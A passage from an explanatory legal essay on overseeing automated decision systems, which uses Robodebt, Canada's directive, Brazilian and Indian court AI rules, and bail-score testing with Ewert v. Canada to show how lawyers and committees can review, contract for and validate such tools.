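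The scheme covered earnings as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so recipients had to find payslips that were several years old, even though the department had legal authority to demand the information from employers. An agency that wants its money back should normally have to prove the debt, particularly if it can get the evidence more easily than the person can. At the design stage, the lawyer can ask what the software will do if a letter goes to an old address and nobody replies.

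### Defaults for missing data

When someone doesn't reply, the software needs a default for the missing data. Designers have to specify it, and no choice is neutral. If the software assumes that the person earned nothing, she can escape a real debt by ignoring the letter. If it uses an average, it can create a debt she doesn't owe, as in the example above, even though an average seems fair. If it stops and passes the case to an official, the agency has to pay for the official's time.

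When the agency is claiming a debt, the software should stop until someone has obtained the fortnightly records. An estimate is easier to defend when the agency is paying the recipient. If a payslip is late, the agency can pay a provisional amount based on last month's earnings and correct it later, which is probably better for the recipient than receiving nothing.

### Reasons, a route to a person and records

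The lawyer should draft the decision letter before the designers choose a model, because some models can't supply the reasons the letter needs. Lord Sales notes that English courts generally resist reasons that officials produce only after someone has challenged a decision. He would allow some flexibility for automated systems, since producing full reasons on the spot could slow the systems down.

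A debt letter should at least state the earnings assumed for each fortnight, where each figure came from and how the agency calculated the debt. The woman in the example would then see A$900 next to a fortnight when she had no job. Agencies worry that people will use detailed reasons to learn how to avoid detection. This concern may justify keeping secret how an agency selects cases for investigation, but not how it calculated a particular person's debt.

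Designers also have to decide who can correct the system's results. If no official can change a result, staff can't favour people they like and the agency can predict its spending, but nobody can fix an obvious mistake. In November 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, criticised a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, says the centre found that the tool often underestimated people's needs, and that the staff who assessed those people were not allowed to adjust the results.

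It would be safer to allow overrides with short written reasons and to count the overrides. As an alternative, Sales (2021), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, suggests letting a dissatisfied person request a slower, more detailed assessment. This keeps ordinary cases fast, but people who don't realise the result is wrong won't ask for the detailed assessment.

For each decision, the system should record the data it used and their source, the version of the rules, the output, and any change an official made. Keeping these records costs money and increases the amount of personal information that could leak, so the agency should set a deletion date after the time for appeals has passed. If a supplier builds the system, the contract has to secure access to the records. The agency should also keep the design papers. Lord Sales expects courts to rely on them more as challenges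 to automated decisions increase. Officials may respond by writing less down, so the agency should require a written reason for each choice on the lawyer's list.

### What the lawyers advised on Robodebt

The government received correct advice about averaging before Robodebt began. Human Services presented its plan to Social Services in October 2014. Two of the officials who heard it did not tell Human Services what they thought of it. One later told the anti-corruption investigators that she had found it risible, and the other said it was so bad he wanted to swear.

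On 7 November, a policy official at Social Services wrote to colleagues that averaging did not comply with the legislation. He said the resulting debts could be legally wrong and that he couldn't see how anyone would defend them before a tribunal or court. A colleague wrote that the department would drop the idea and tell Human Services once it had the final legal advice.

A departmental lawyer did not reply until 18 December, when he wrote in a single sentence that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". He was right, but his reply was less useful than the policy official's email. An official who wants to proceed can read "may not" as a manageable risk, and the lawyer did not suggest a lawful alternative. Nobody at Social Services told Human Services about the advice before Christmas.

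Human Services was meanwhile drafting its budget proposal. Someone had marked on the checklist that the department had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft or the checklist.

In January 2015, Human Services asked its lawyers whether it could send notices online and apply the result automatically if someone failed to respond. SBS reports that the department sought legal advice three times that year without explicitly asking whether averaging was lawful. A lawyer can answer a narrow question correctly and still miss the main problem, so she should ask to see the whole design.

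The cabinet committee that approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 received a proposal that did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle to it. A royal commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both. The anti-corruption commission found that he had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

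Public criticism led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to investigate in 2017. By then, Social Services had a new legal advice, which the royal commission found to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The department gave the Ombudsman both this advice and the earlier one from 2014. It claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and did not provide the instructions behind it. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

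Social Services got further advice from the law firm Clayton Utz in August 2018 and didn't share it. According to Lawyers Weekly, the royal commission found that if Social Services had disclosed the advice, Human Services should have consulted the Solicitor-General earlier. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that the government had no proper legal basis for debts based solely on averaging. Human Services then waited six weeks before telling Social Services.

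### What the Royal Commission said and what followed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) criticised lawyers who left advice in draft or kept it to themselves, and a hierarchical culture that compromised their independence. It did not find that the lawyers of 2014 had misread the statute. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes described departmental legal advice on averaging as "about as lame as you can get". JURIST's *Australia royal commission* (2023) reports that a former chief counsel of Social Services told her he had known of three pieces of adverse advice but did not pass them on because he thought they no longer mattered.

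Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, assigns major responsibility to senior departmental leaders and to heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts. This seems fair, because a junior lawyer can give the right answer and still have no way to reach the minister. Rules on reporting problems up the hierarchy therefore help only if her superiors follow them too.

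Several of the commission's recommendations would fix specific failures in this case. Every budget proposal should state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, and include any legal advice on that question. A department that receives draft legal advice should, within three months, either have it finalised or record why it decided not to. The legal division should oversee the department's answers to the Ombudsman. For automated decisions, the commission wanted a consistent legal framework, a clear way to seek review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

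The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has implemented the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman. New directions on government legal work took effect on 2 March 2026, according to Lander & Rogers' *New Commonwealth legal services directions commenced 2 March 2026*.

Reform of automated decision-making has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting on a framework in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft. Tin Tức reports that a bill introduced by independent MP Kate Chaney in September 2026 was still before the lower house. The bill would require agencies to tell people when automated systems are used to make decisions, explain the basis for those decisions and guarantee a right to request review.

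Individual accountability has been limited. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. The anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but began an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026, it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four, including Annette Musolino, a former chief counsel of Human Services. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient. None of the best-known outcomes involved a professional body disciplining a lawyer.

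### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government requires departments to do much of this review. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and covers systems that make administrative decisions or related assessments about people. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage. Before using a system, they must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels according to its likely effects.

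From the second level up, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The experts may come from another public body, a university or a contractor. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

In Australia, officials chose whether to consult lawyers and what to ask them. Under Canada's directive, Human Services would have had to consult its own lawyers in 2014 and later publish an assessment. If the assessment had described the averaging, welfare advocates might have noticed it before the first letters went out. But a duty to consult doesn't oblige anyone to follow the advice, and Social Services did consult a lawyer before the scheme began.

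There is little evidence that Canadian departments comply with the directive. They had published only a few dozen impact assessments by late 2025, when a new public register listed more than 400 federal AI systems. Many of those systems do not make or support decisions about individuals, so the difference doesn't prove widespread breach. Departments also decide for themselves whether a tool falls within the directive. Canada's immigration department, for example, says that Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool its officers use to process visa applications in bulk, does not make decisions. Immigration lawyers have questioned why it had no impact assessment, since the way a tool presents a file can influence the officer reading it.

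The directive is also an internal government policy, so a department's decisions are not automatically invalid if it ignores the directive. A person refused a visa still has to persuade a court that the decision was unreasonable or the procedure unfair.

### Expert review and the risk of early approval

Lord Sales doubts that departments can assess their own systems well, especially if they hired a company to build them because they lacked the expertise. In the 2021 article, he proposes an independent algorithm commission staffed by programmers, assisted by lawyers and ethicists. It would examine commercially sensitive code in confidence, invite comments from interested groups and publish as much of its findings as possible. Courts could refer technical questions to the commission, which could refer human rights questions to the courts. He returns to the idea in a footnote to his 2025 lecture,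 as a possible way for courts to deal with faults that affect many people.

He acknowledges that the commission would be expensive and would mean one group of experts supervising another. To address the second problem, he proposes making the commission's procedures and reports as open as possible. He thinks the cost is proportionate to the risks but does not estimate it. A commission with too few staff would have to choose which systems to examine.

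Programmers alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because its software did what officials had asked it to do. The commission's lawyers would have had to compare the formula with the statute. They would also have needed the power to obtain the department's legal advice and the instructions behind it, because the Ombudsman, who was also independent, reached the wrong conclusion after officials misled him. The royal commission recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity was still calling for an independent regulator.

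Any early review, whether by a department's lawyers or by outside experts, can also protect a bad system. Once a lawyer has approved a design, managers can answer later complaints by saying it has legal clearance. The lawyer may be reluctant to admit that she missed something, particularly if she helped shape the design. She may also have approved an outline that the programmers have since changed. In Robodebt, a tick on a checklist and the Ombudsman's favourable report made the scheme look safer than it was.

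This is a good reason to limit what an approval covers, but not to keep lawyers out until the end. By then the agency has spent the money, and its managers have even more reason to want a favourable answer. A lawyer's opinion should include the specification she reviewed, the question she was asked, the facts she assumed and the changes that would require a new opinion. For a scheme like Robodebt, one assumption would be that the department holds actual earnings for each fortnight. An official who later read the opinion could check whether that was still true.

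## Deciding whether a court should adopt a system

A court can be better off without a system even if it has the legal power to use it and the design follows the statute. For example, the tool may work badly on local cases, or the supplier may refuse to let anyone inspect it. Someone has to weigh these points and be able to reject the system, and it isn't always clear who.

DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026), two research organisations that UNDP commissioned to study AI in India's courts, found that adoption there often starts with a personal contact. Suppliers approach judges or registrars and demonstrate their products. One judicial officer bought an AI tool from the computer equipment budget. Courts use the word "pilot" for almost anything short of full deployment, and some pilots run for months with no agreed end. If the supplier then withdraws a free tool that staff depend on, the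 court may feel it has to pay to keep it.

A pilot in a live courtroom affects litigants, so the court should approve it before it starts. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab recommend that every pilot have clear documentation, stated measures of success, a way to tell whether the tool caused any change and, ideally, a fixed period. A committee can also require the pilot to stop at the end of that period unless the members vote to continue it.

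### Who sits on the committee and who can refuse

India's Supreme Court and High Courts leave decisions about adopting a system to computer or AI committees, whose members are often judges without the technical knowledge to spot risks. Karnataka's High Court can invite technical experts to its committee. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab want each High Court to employ permanent technical staff under a chief information officer, partly because a purchase can stall when the judge who backed it moves to another post. Some people in the courts object that permanent staff may not keep up with the technology and would have uncertain careers.

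A committee for a single court should include a judge who hears the relevant cases, a staff member who will use the tool, the court's lawyer and someone who can read a test report. It also needs someone who represents the people the tool will affect. For example, a public defender may know that many of her clients have no fixed address, which could count against them when a bail tool scores their risk of absconding.

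Before they vote, committee members need papers including a statement of the problem, the lawyer's opinion on the design, the supplier's test results as counts of people or documents, the results of a local test, the draft contract and the full cost after any free period. The statement of the problem should contain current figures. For example, the committee can't tell whether transcription software makes fewer mistakes than stenographers unless someone has counted the stenographers' mistakes. The committee should also ask whether the court could solve the problem by changing a procedure or hiring someone.

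The committee's terms should name who can refuse to approve a system. If the members only advise the chief judge, they can only recommend against it. One workable rule would let the technical member or the court's lawyer delay approval until the court answers a specific objection in writing. The chief judge could still overrule the objection, but she would have to publish her reasons.

### Brazil's risk classes

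Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts, set binding rules for them on AI in *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The resolution replaced one from 2020 that predated the spread of generative AI. Each court that builds or buys a system rates the system's risk itself, usually during testing, based on factors such as the possible effect on fundamental rights, the complexity of the model and the amount of sensitive data.

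The council bars courts from using a system whose results nobody can review, or one that recognises emotions from biometric patterns. Courts may not rank people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. They may not base a judicial decision on a system that assesses people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending, or base a decision in a labour case on personal profiles. The English translation from the National Council of Justice leaves out the part about labour cases, so foreign lawyers should check the Portuguese text.

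An annex sorts permitted uses into high and low risk. Weighing evidence, classifying facts as crimes and determining how the law applies to particular facts are high risk. Summarising documents, transcribing hearings and drafting supporting text for a judge are low risk if a person supervises the work.

A high-risk system needs an algorithmic impact assessment, which the court must keep up to date, with public participation where possible. Before putting the system into use, the court must also document it in plain language and, where technically possible, use representative data and automatic logs. It must register every system, whatever its risk, on a national platform called Sinapses, which also holds the public summary of each impact assessment. The court must register high-risk systems before development begins, but courts usually rate risk during testing, so they have to guess the rating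 early.

A national committee supervises this process. It can change a court's rating, order an impact assessment or an audit, and set a deadline for correcting a breach. It cannot impose discipline, but it can report breaches to the bodies that can. Courts need its prior permission only for high-risk facial recognition and biometric analysis. They approve all other systems they want to use themselves, and if the committee intervenes, it does so afterwards.

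If a court offers no generative AI tool made for judicial work, CNJ allows a judge to subscribe privately to a commercial one without the court's approval. The judge must take training, avoid high-risk uses, keep confidential material out unless it is anonymised or otherwise effectively protected, and tell the court about the tool. Kerala's High Court, by contrast, lets district courts use only AI tools that it has approved. Kerala's rule makes AI use easier to supervise, but if approval is slow, staff may secretly use unapproved tools. CNJ's rule gives judges less reason to hide a tool because they can report it openly.

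### India's four assessments

Kerala's policy also makes the High Court's IT committee responsible for oversight. When DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab wrote in February 2026, no other Indian High Court had a policy of its own. The Supreme Court's research centre published a white paper with proposed guidelines in November 2025. The white paper prescribes penalties for law clerks who use generative AI, but doesn't settle who is liable when a court's own system causes harm.

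DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab propose a framework of four assessments to fill the gap. No court has to use it.

- The **readiness assessment** is about the court: its rules, staff, equipment, data and reasons for wanting AI.
- The **risk assessment** is about the proposed use, including the kinds of cases and litigants involved.
- The **technical assessment** is about the particular tool and its supplier.
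- The **continuing assessment** starts once the tool is in use.

A court passes the readiness assessment only if it answers every essential question positively and scores at least 60 percent overall. Otherwise it has to fix the problems before going further. The risk assessment then places the proposed use in one of four classes. A low-risk tool can go ahead with basic safeguards, and a medium-risk tool needs firm assurances from the supplier. A high-risk tool must also score at least 60 percent on the full technical assessment. The court should not use AI at all for uses in the highest class.

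The framework's designers criticise schemes that divide AI into high and low risk, because people become careless about tools with the "low" label. Their own scheme has more classes, but it still lets a court adopt a low-risk tool without the full technical assessment, so the criticism partly applies to it too.

### A transcription tool and a bail score

Suppose a court is considering software that transcribes witness testimony while a stenographer corrects the text. In Brazil this is a low-risk use, provided that a responsible person makes the final check. The court registers the tool with a short description and reviews it from time to time, but doesn't have to carry out an impact assessment.

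Under the Indian framework, the court first has to check that it has good microphones, reliable power, trained staff and rules on telling litigants about AI. The risk level of a transcription tool then depends on who is speaking. The tool would probably count as low risk in a contract dispute between two companies, but it would deserve a higher risk rating if a survivor of sexual violence were testifying in a dialect that was rare in the training data. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab warn that transcription software can get dialects wrong and fill pauses with words nobody said, which can prejudice a hesitant witness. The court could approve the tool for commercial cases and refuse it elsewhere. Brazil's annex doesn't make this distinction, although a careful court could still apply it.

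If the supplier added a feature that marks where a witness sounds frightened, the tool would move from low risk to prohibited in Brazil, because the feature recognises emotions from the voice. The court would find out in time only if the supplier had to announce changes.

A bail score is harder to classify. If it estimates the chance that a defendant will commit another offence, Brazil's ban applies, however well the score performs in tests. If it predicts missed hearings, like the hypothetical score used earlier, the ban may not apply, because missing a hearing is not usually a crime. The score would probably still be high risk, since the annex includes systems that identify people's behavioural patterns in that category. The supplier might argue that the score only helps the judge prepare to decide, and the annex does class preparatory tasks as low risk. The national committee could reject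 this argument and reclassify the score, but only if it knew about the score.

The Indian framework includes bail among the decisions where an error can cause irreversible harm, so a bail score would fall into one of the two highest risk classes. A score in the top class cannot go ahead, but one in the class below, "high risk", can if it gets 60 percent in the technical assessment. A score belongs in the top class only if harm is assured whatever safeguards the court adopts. An honest assessor will rarely be that certain, so a bail score could easily end up in the lower class, even though the framework's designers want to confine AI in the judiciary to assistive work.

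### What a score of 60 percent can hide

Suppose the technical assessment covers five topics worth 20 points each, and two suppliers offer bail scores. The topics and points here are invented.

| Topic | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Company and finances | 20 | 12 |
| Data security | 20 | 12 |
| Documents and training | 18 | 12 |
| Accuracy on local cases | 2 | 12 |
| Error rates for different groups | 0 | 12 |
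| Total | 60 | 60 |

Both suppliers pass with the same total. Supplier B is mediocre at everything. Supplier A runs a sound and secure company but has almost no evidence that its score works, and none that it works equally well for different groups. Encryption can't make up for that missing evidence, but in the total, points for encryption can offset missing points for accuracy.

Essential questions prevent this, because a single "no" stops the process. The framework's instructions mention them for the readiness assessment, but a high-risk tool needs only a reasonably high score on the technical assessment. A court that uses the framework should add its own essential questions. For a bail score, it might ask whether the supplier has tested the score on local cases, whether the results include error rates for each group, and whether the court can repeat the test.

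A total can mislead in other ways. Topics with more questions count for more, so a form with thirty questions on security and three on accuracy is mostly a security check. Assessors can also raise a score by leaving questions out. A tool that earns 27 points from 50 one-point questions fails with 54 percent, but it passes with 61 percent if someone marks six of the failed questions "not applicable" and removes them. A tool can also earn a point for a question such as "Has the supplier tested for bias?" even if the test found a lot of bias.

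The answers may also be unreliable, because the supplier completes the technical assessment. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab themselves report that Indian courts cannot check suppliers' guarantees about data. The committee should therefore ask for a document supporting each important answer and have someone outside the project check a sample.

Scoring still has advantages over the informal approach it would replace, because it makes a court ask every supplier the same questions and leaves a record that remains when a judge transfers. But nobody has shown that tools scoring above 60 percent fail less often than tools scoring below it. The designers developed the framework within six months, tested it only internally and expect it to need refinement in different courts. The committee should publish the results for each topic and treat the total as a reason to continue the discussion.

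Other guides rely less on totals. CEPEJ's assessment tool, adopted in 2023, turns the five principles of its ethical charter on AI into a checklist, so a court must decide for itself how serious each gap is. The readiness guide from the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports American state courts, focuses more on getting organised, advising courts to set up governance first and begin with a low-risk project. That is sensible for a court with no experience of AI, but a court already considering a bail score needs something closer to the Indian technical assessment.

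### Contract terms for later oversight

A court has the most bargaining power when it is deciding whether to approve a system. Once staff depend on the system, the supplier has little reason to agree to an audit. The court's lawyer should therefore secure the following terms before anyone signs, even if the first year is free.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What the court can then do |
|---|---|---|
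| Logs | Record the input, output, software version and any human change, and give the court a copy | Reconstruct a decision for an appeal |
| Version notices | Announce changes in advance, including changes to another company's model inside the product | Repeat the test before the change takes effect |
| Test access | Provide a separate copy for testing and allow the court to publish the results | Check accuracy without the supplier's help |
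| Audit rights | Let an outside expert examine data, test reports and, if necessary, code in confidence | Investigate a suspected fault |
| Suspension | Accept that the court can stop using the system at once without a penalty | Protect people while it investigates |
| Incident reports | Report serious faults by a deadline, including faults found at other customers | Look for the same fault in its own cases |
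| Data and exit | Use court data only as agreed and return it in a usable form | Change suppliers |

Brazil's rules include examples of some of these terms. CNJ requires electronic case systems to display a list of the AI models they use, with version numbers, and to update it at least once a year and after any significant change. Courts must keep a copy of the datasets behind each important version of a system they develop for at least a year after replacing them. They must report an adverse event to the national committee within 72 hours of identifying it, so they need suppliers to tell them about faults quickly. Contracts with technology companies must allow the court to terminate if the company ignores Brazilian law or court rulings. But audits don't require unrestricted access to source code, and courts need not deposit the code on Sinapses if the licence restricts public sharing.

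India's Supreme Court covered fewer issues in its 2023 tender for transcription software. The bid document banned sharing data with third parties and required human oversight, annual staff training, bug fixes and upgrades. It did not require suppliers to show that their training data were free from bias. A right to upgrades also does not guarantee advance notice of them. Under such a contract, a supplier can release an overnight upgrade that improves the software overall but makes it worse for one dialect.

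Suppliers will resist some of these terms, sometimes with good reason. Many court products are simple programs built on a much larger company's language model, which that company may change without the supplier's agreement. The supplier can't promise to prevent such changes, but it can promise to pass on notices of them and to keep using a fixed version for as long as the larger company offers one. A single district court has little bargaining power, so courts do better to negotiate together. If a supplier still refuses both test access and suspension, the court should refuse the tool, because it would have no way to find a fault and no right to stop using the system if it found one.

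### When judges approve a system and later rule on it

Suppose a judge sits on the committee that approves a bail score, and a year later a defendant argues before her that the score is unlawful. She may sincerely believe she can decide fairly, but the defendant will notice that she would have to go against her own earlier decision to rule in the defendant's favor.

In the United States, the ABA's Model Code of Judicial Conduct disqualifies a judge whenever her impartiality might reasonably be questioned. Her committee work on AI would not always meet that test. If she voted on general rules for AI three years ago, she has said little about a defendant's argument against a particular score. But she should step aside if she examined that score, answered the objection he now raises, and voted to approve the score anyway.

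The European Court of Human Rights has made a similar distinction. In *Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995), four of the five judges who ruled on a regulation had earlier advised the government on its draft, and the court found a violation of the right to an impartial tribunal. In *McGonnell v. United Kingdom* (2000), it found a violation because the judge in a planning appeal in Guernsey had presided over the assembly that adopted the plan. But in *Kleyn v. Netherlands* (2003), which concerned a railway, it found no violation, because the judges' institution had advised on the underlying legislation and not on the decision being challenged. None of these cases involved software, but they suggest that a judge who approved a particular tool is more open to a challenge over impartiality than one who helped write a general policy.

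The problem is worst at the top of a court system, where there may be nobody else to hear the case. Kerala's High Court approves the tools its district courts use and also hears challenges from those courts. In Brazil, the president of the CNJ is also the president of the Supreme Federal Court, which hears challenges to the council's acts. One possible ground for such a challenge is the principle of legality, which requires public bodies to have a legal basis for what they do. *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário e a legalidade da Resolução* (Spohr and Fontanela, 2025) examines whether the council's rules on generative AI breach that principle.

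It is better to divide the work between judges and a technical and administrative panel than to keep judges off approval committees altogether. Excluding them would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also remove the people who know how a hearing works, and it could leave a justice ministry choosing the software that judges use in cases against the government. Judges can define the problem, state which errors they find unacceptable and set general policy, while the panel approves the individual product. If the panel needs a judge, she can be retired or come from a court that won't hear the challenges, as when a civil judge helps assess a bail score.

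On Brazil's national committee, judges, council members, staff and representatives of the judicial training schools can vote. The bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats but no votes. There is a good argument for this, since prosecutors and defence lawyers appear before the courts and should not control the tools judges use. But it also means that any mistake the committee makes will have been approved only by people inside the judiciary. The bar and prosecutors do have a right to see impact assessments and to ask the committee to consider an audit if there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights. A court could give non-voting members more influence by requiring the committee to publish a written answer to any objection they raise.

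The committee should also record who voted, what each member knew and whether any member had dealings with the supplier. Its approval should state that the members have not decided whether the system is lawful, so that nobody can present the approval as a ruling. When someone challenges the system, the court should tell both sides which of its judges took part in the approval and, if it can, assign the case to a judge who did not. If every available judge took part, courts in many countries allow one of them to hear the case out of necessity. That judge should disclose her role at the start, and an appeal to judges who had no part in the approval becomes especially important.

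## Testing a system before it is used

A court considering a bail score needs to test it on its own cases in six steps. The court states the task, chooses the reference standard, draws a local sample, fixes the pass marks, checks the results for subgroups and has outsiders repeat the work. The order matters most for the pass marks, which the court must fix before testing the system, because anyone who wants it adopted will be tempted to set them just below the results it achieved. Each step involves some choices for lawyers and judges and others for statisticians.

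### Stating the task

The court should be able to state the task in one sentence, such as "estimate how likely a defendant released by this court is to miss a hearing before the case ends". Lawyers have to choose the outcome to predict, because the law must allow a judge to consider it. If the bail statute permits detention only to secure attendance, even an accurate prediction of rearrest is no use. A statistician then checks whether the outcome can be measured from the court's records.

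The court must also decide what the test should measure. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good result on one question doesn't settle the others. In a study covered by the review, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, an American bail score, produced more errors than judges did on their own. A test on past cases can answer the first question and sometimes the second, but the third needs an experiment in which judges see the score in some cases and not in others.

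### Choosing the reference standard

To test a benefit calculator, a lawyer works out by hand the payments the statute requires in some cases and compares them with the calculator's results. She should include awkward cases, such as a claimant who starts a job in the middle of a month, because Robodebt's averaging would have passed a test that included only people with steady wages. Programmers can run thousands of cases through the code, but a lawyer has to supply or approve the correct payments.

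For a risk score, the reference standard is a recorded event. Many validation studies use rearrest, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that the number of recorded crimes depends partly on police resources. They have more confidence in tests based on missed hearings, which courts record themselves. Rearrest can also make a score look better than it is. Where police patrol heavily, the same patrols produce both the earlier arrests that go into the score and the later arrests that seem to confirm it. Statisticians can estimate how far rearrest differs from crime, but whether to accept it as a substitute is a legal choice.

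Detained defendants have no outcome to record, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The simplest solution is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. This fails if judges detained them for reasons missing from the data, such as something a defendant said in court.

In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw a similar mix of defendants. For people detained by strict judges, the researchers based their estimates on the later behaviour of people whom only the lenient judges released. This didn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so the researchers calculated results for them under several assumptions. A lawyer reading a test of this kind should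 ask how many of the outcomes came from records and how many were estimates.

### Drawing a local sample

The test sample should consist of recent cases from the court that will use the score, excluding any the supplier used to build it. A statistician works out how many cases the court needs, which depends on how rare the outcome is, and draws them at random. Lawyers decide who the sample must include, such as defendants with no fixed address. Hard-to-find files should stay in the sample, since they may belong to the people for whom the score works worst.

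A risk score works only if the people it assesses are similar, in ways that matter to risk, to those in the original research, according to Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders*. Published results vary enough to make this a concern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a review of six pretrial tools found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing tools, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, with the lowest figure below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In studies with more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75, so chance probably explains some of the extreme results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence can't establish which tools predict best or how they would perform elsewhere.

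The staff who will use the system should enter the data for the test, because they can make mistakes or interpret questions differently. The Government of British Columbia evaluated an assessment that its probation officers complete, and found that it predicted reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. The officers gave fairly consistent overall ratings but less consistent answers to individual questions. Some officers recorded a need only if they thought it had contributed to the offence, while others recorded every need they saw. A court can check for such differences by having two officers assess the same files separately.

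### Fixing the pass marks

Before anyone sees the test results, the committee should write down the cut-off, the performance the score must achieve and what will happen if it fails. These are legal choices. The statistician's job is to estimate how far the measured figures could be from the true ones, so that the committee can decide whether a narrow pass is good enough.

The hypothetical bail score described earlier had a false positive rate of 20 percent, and 47 percent of its flags were correct. It would pass if the committee required a false positive rate below 25 percent, but fail if the committee required at least half the flags to be correct. A committee that already knew these figures could choose the requirement that gave the result it wanted.

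If judges will see a percentage and not just a flag, the committee also needs a pass mark for calibration. It might require that 25 to 35 percent of people given a 30 percent risk of missing a hearing actually miss one. The committee will probably have to ask for this test specifically, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies measure calibration.

The committee should also compare the score with what judges do now. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. In the researchers' simulations, following their algorithm could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7 percent, or detention by up to 41.9 percent. A score with many errors may therefore be better than current practice. But the researchers assumed that courts would follow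 the algorithm, which was more complex than those most courts use.

### Testing subgroups and *Ewert v. Canada*

A score can pass a test on the whole sample and still be useless for a group that makes up 5 percent of it. Lawyers should choose which groups to test, based on discrimination law and on who lives in the area. Statisticians can add groups for which they expect the score to work differently, and must say when a group is too small for a reliable result.

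Canada's prison service failed for years to carry out such a test. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two concurrent life sentences for murder and attempted murder, began a legal challenge in 2000. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools* (2018), he objected to five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results could affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences.

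Canadian law requires the federal prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that the service had breached this duty by relying on psychological tests that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenting judges thought the duty covered the accuracy of records, not whether a psychological test works.

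The majority did not find that the tools were inaccurate, and they rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because the evidence did not show that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. He would have struggled to prove this because the service had not done the research. His statutory claim succeeded because it was enough to show that the service knew about the concern and had not looked into it. Lawyers for agencies in other countries should therefore check whether their own statutes or data protection law impose a similar duty of accuracy.

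The court did not order the service to stop using the tools, but said it had to research them if it wanted to continue. Lee, Hanson and Blais, in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, later used five Canadian samples to compare 653 Indigenous people with 1,560 white people, all with a history of sexual crimes. Public Safety Canada concludes from the results that there is enough evidence to use Static-99R, a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools, for Indigenous people, but not enough to use Static-2002R, a closely related tool. A good result for one tool therefore can't justify using another, even a similar one.

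The Correctional Service of Canada has also re-examined the scale it uses to help set a prisoner's first security level. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) tested the scale for Indigenous men, and McKendy and colleagues tested it separately for Indigenous women. The service's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) notes that the prison ombudsman had recommended better communication about the progress of such research.

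### When outcome rates differ between groups

Subgroup results often leave the committee with a choice that better software can't remove. Suppose a court tests a score on two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 50 percent have the outcome the score is meant to predict, and in group B, 20 percent do. In both groups, the score flags 70 percent of the people who have the outcome, and 70 percent of the people it flags have the outcome.

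| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged correctly | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 60 |
| Flags that are right | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but among people who do not have the outcome, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group.

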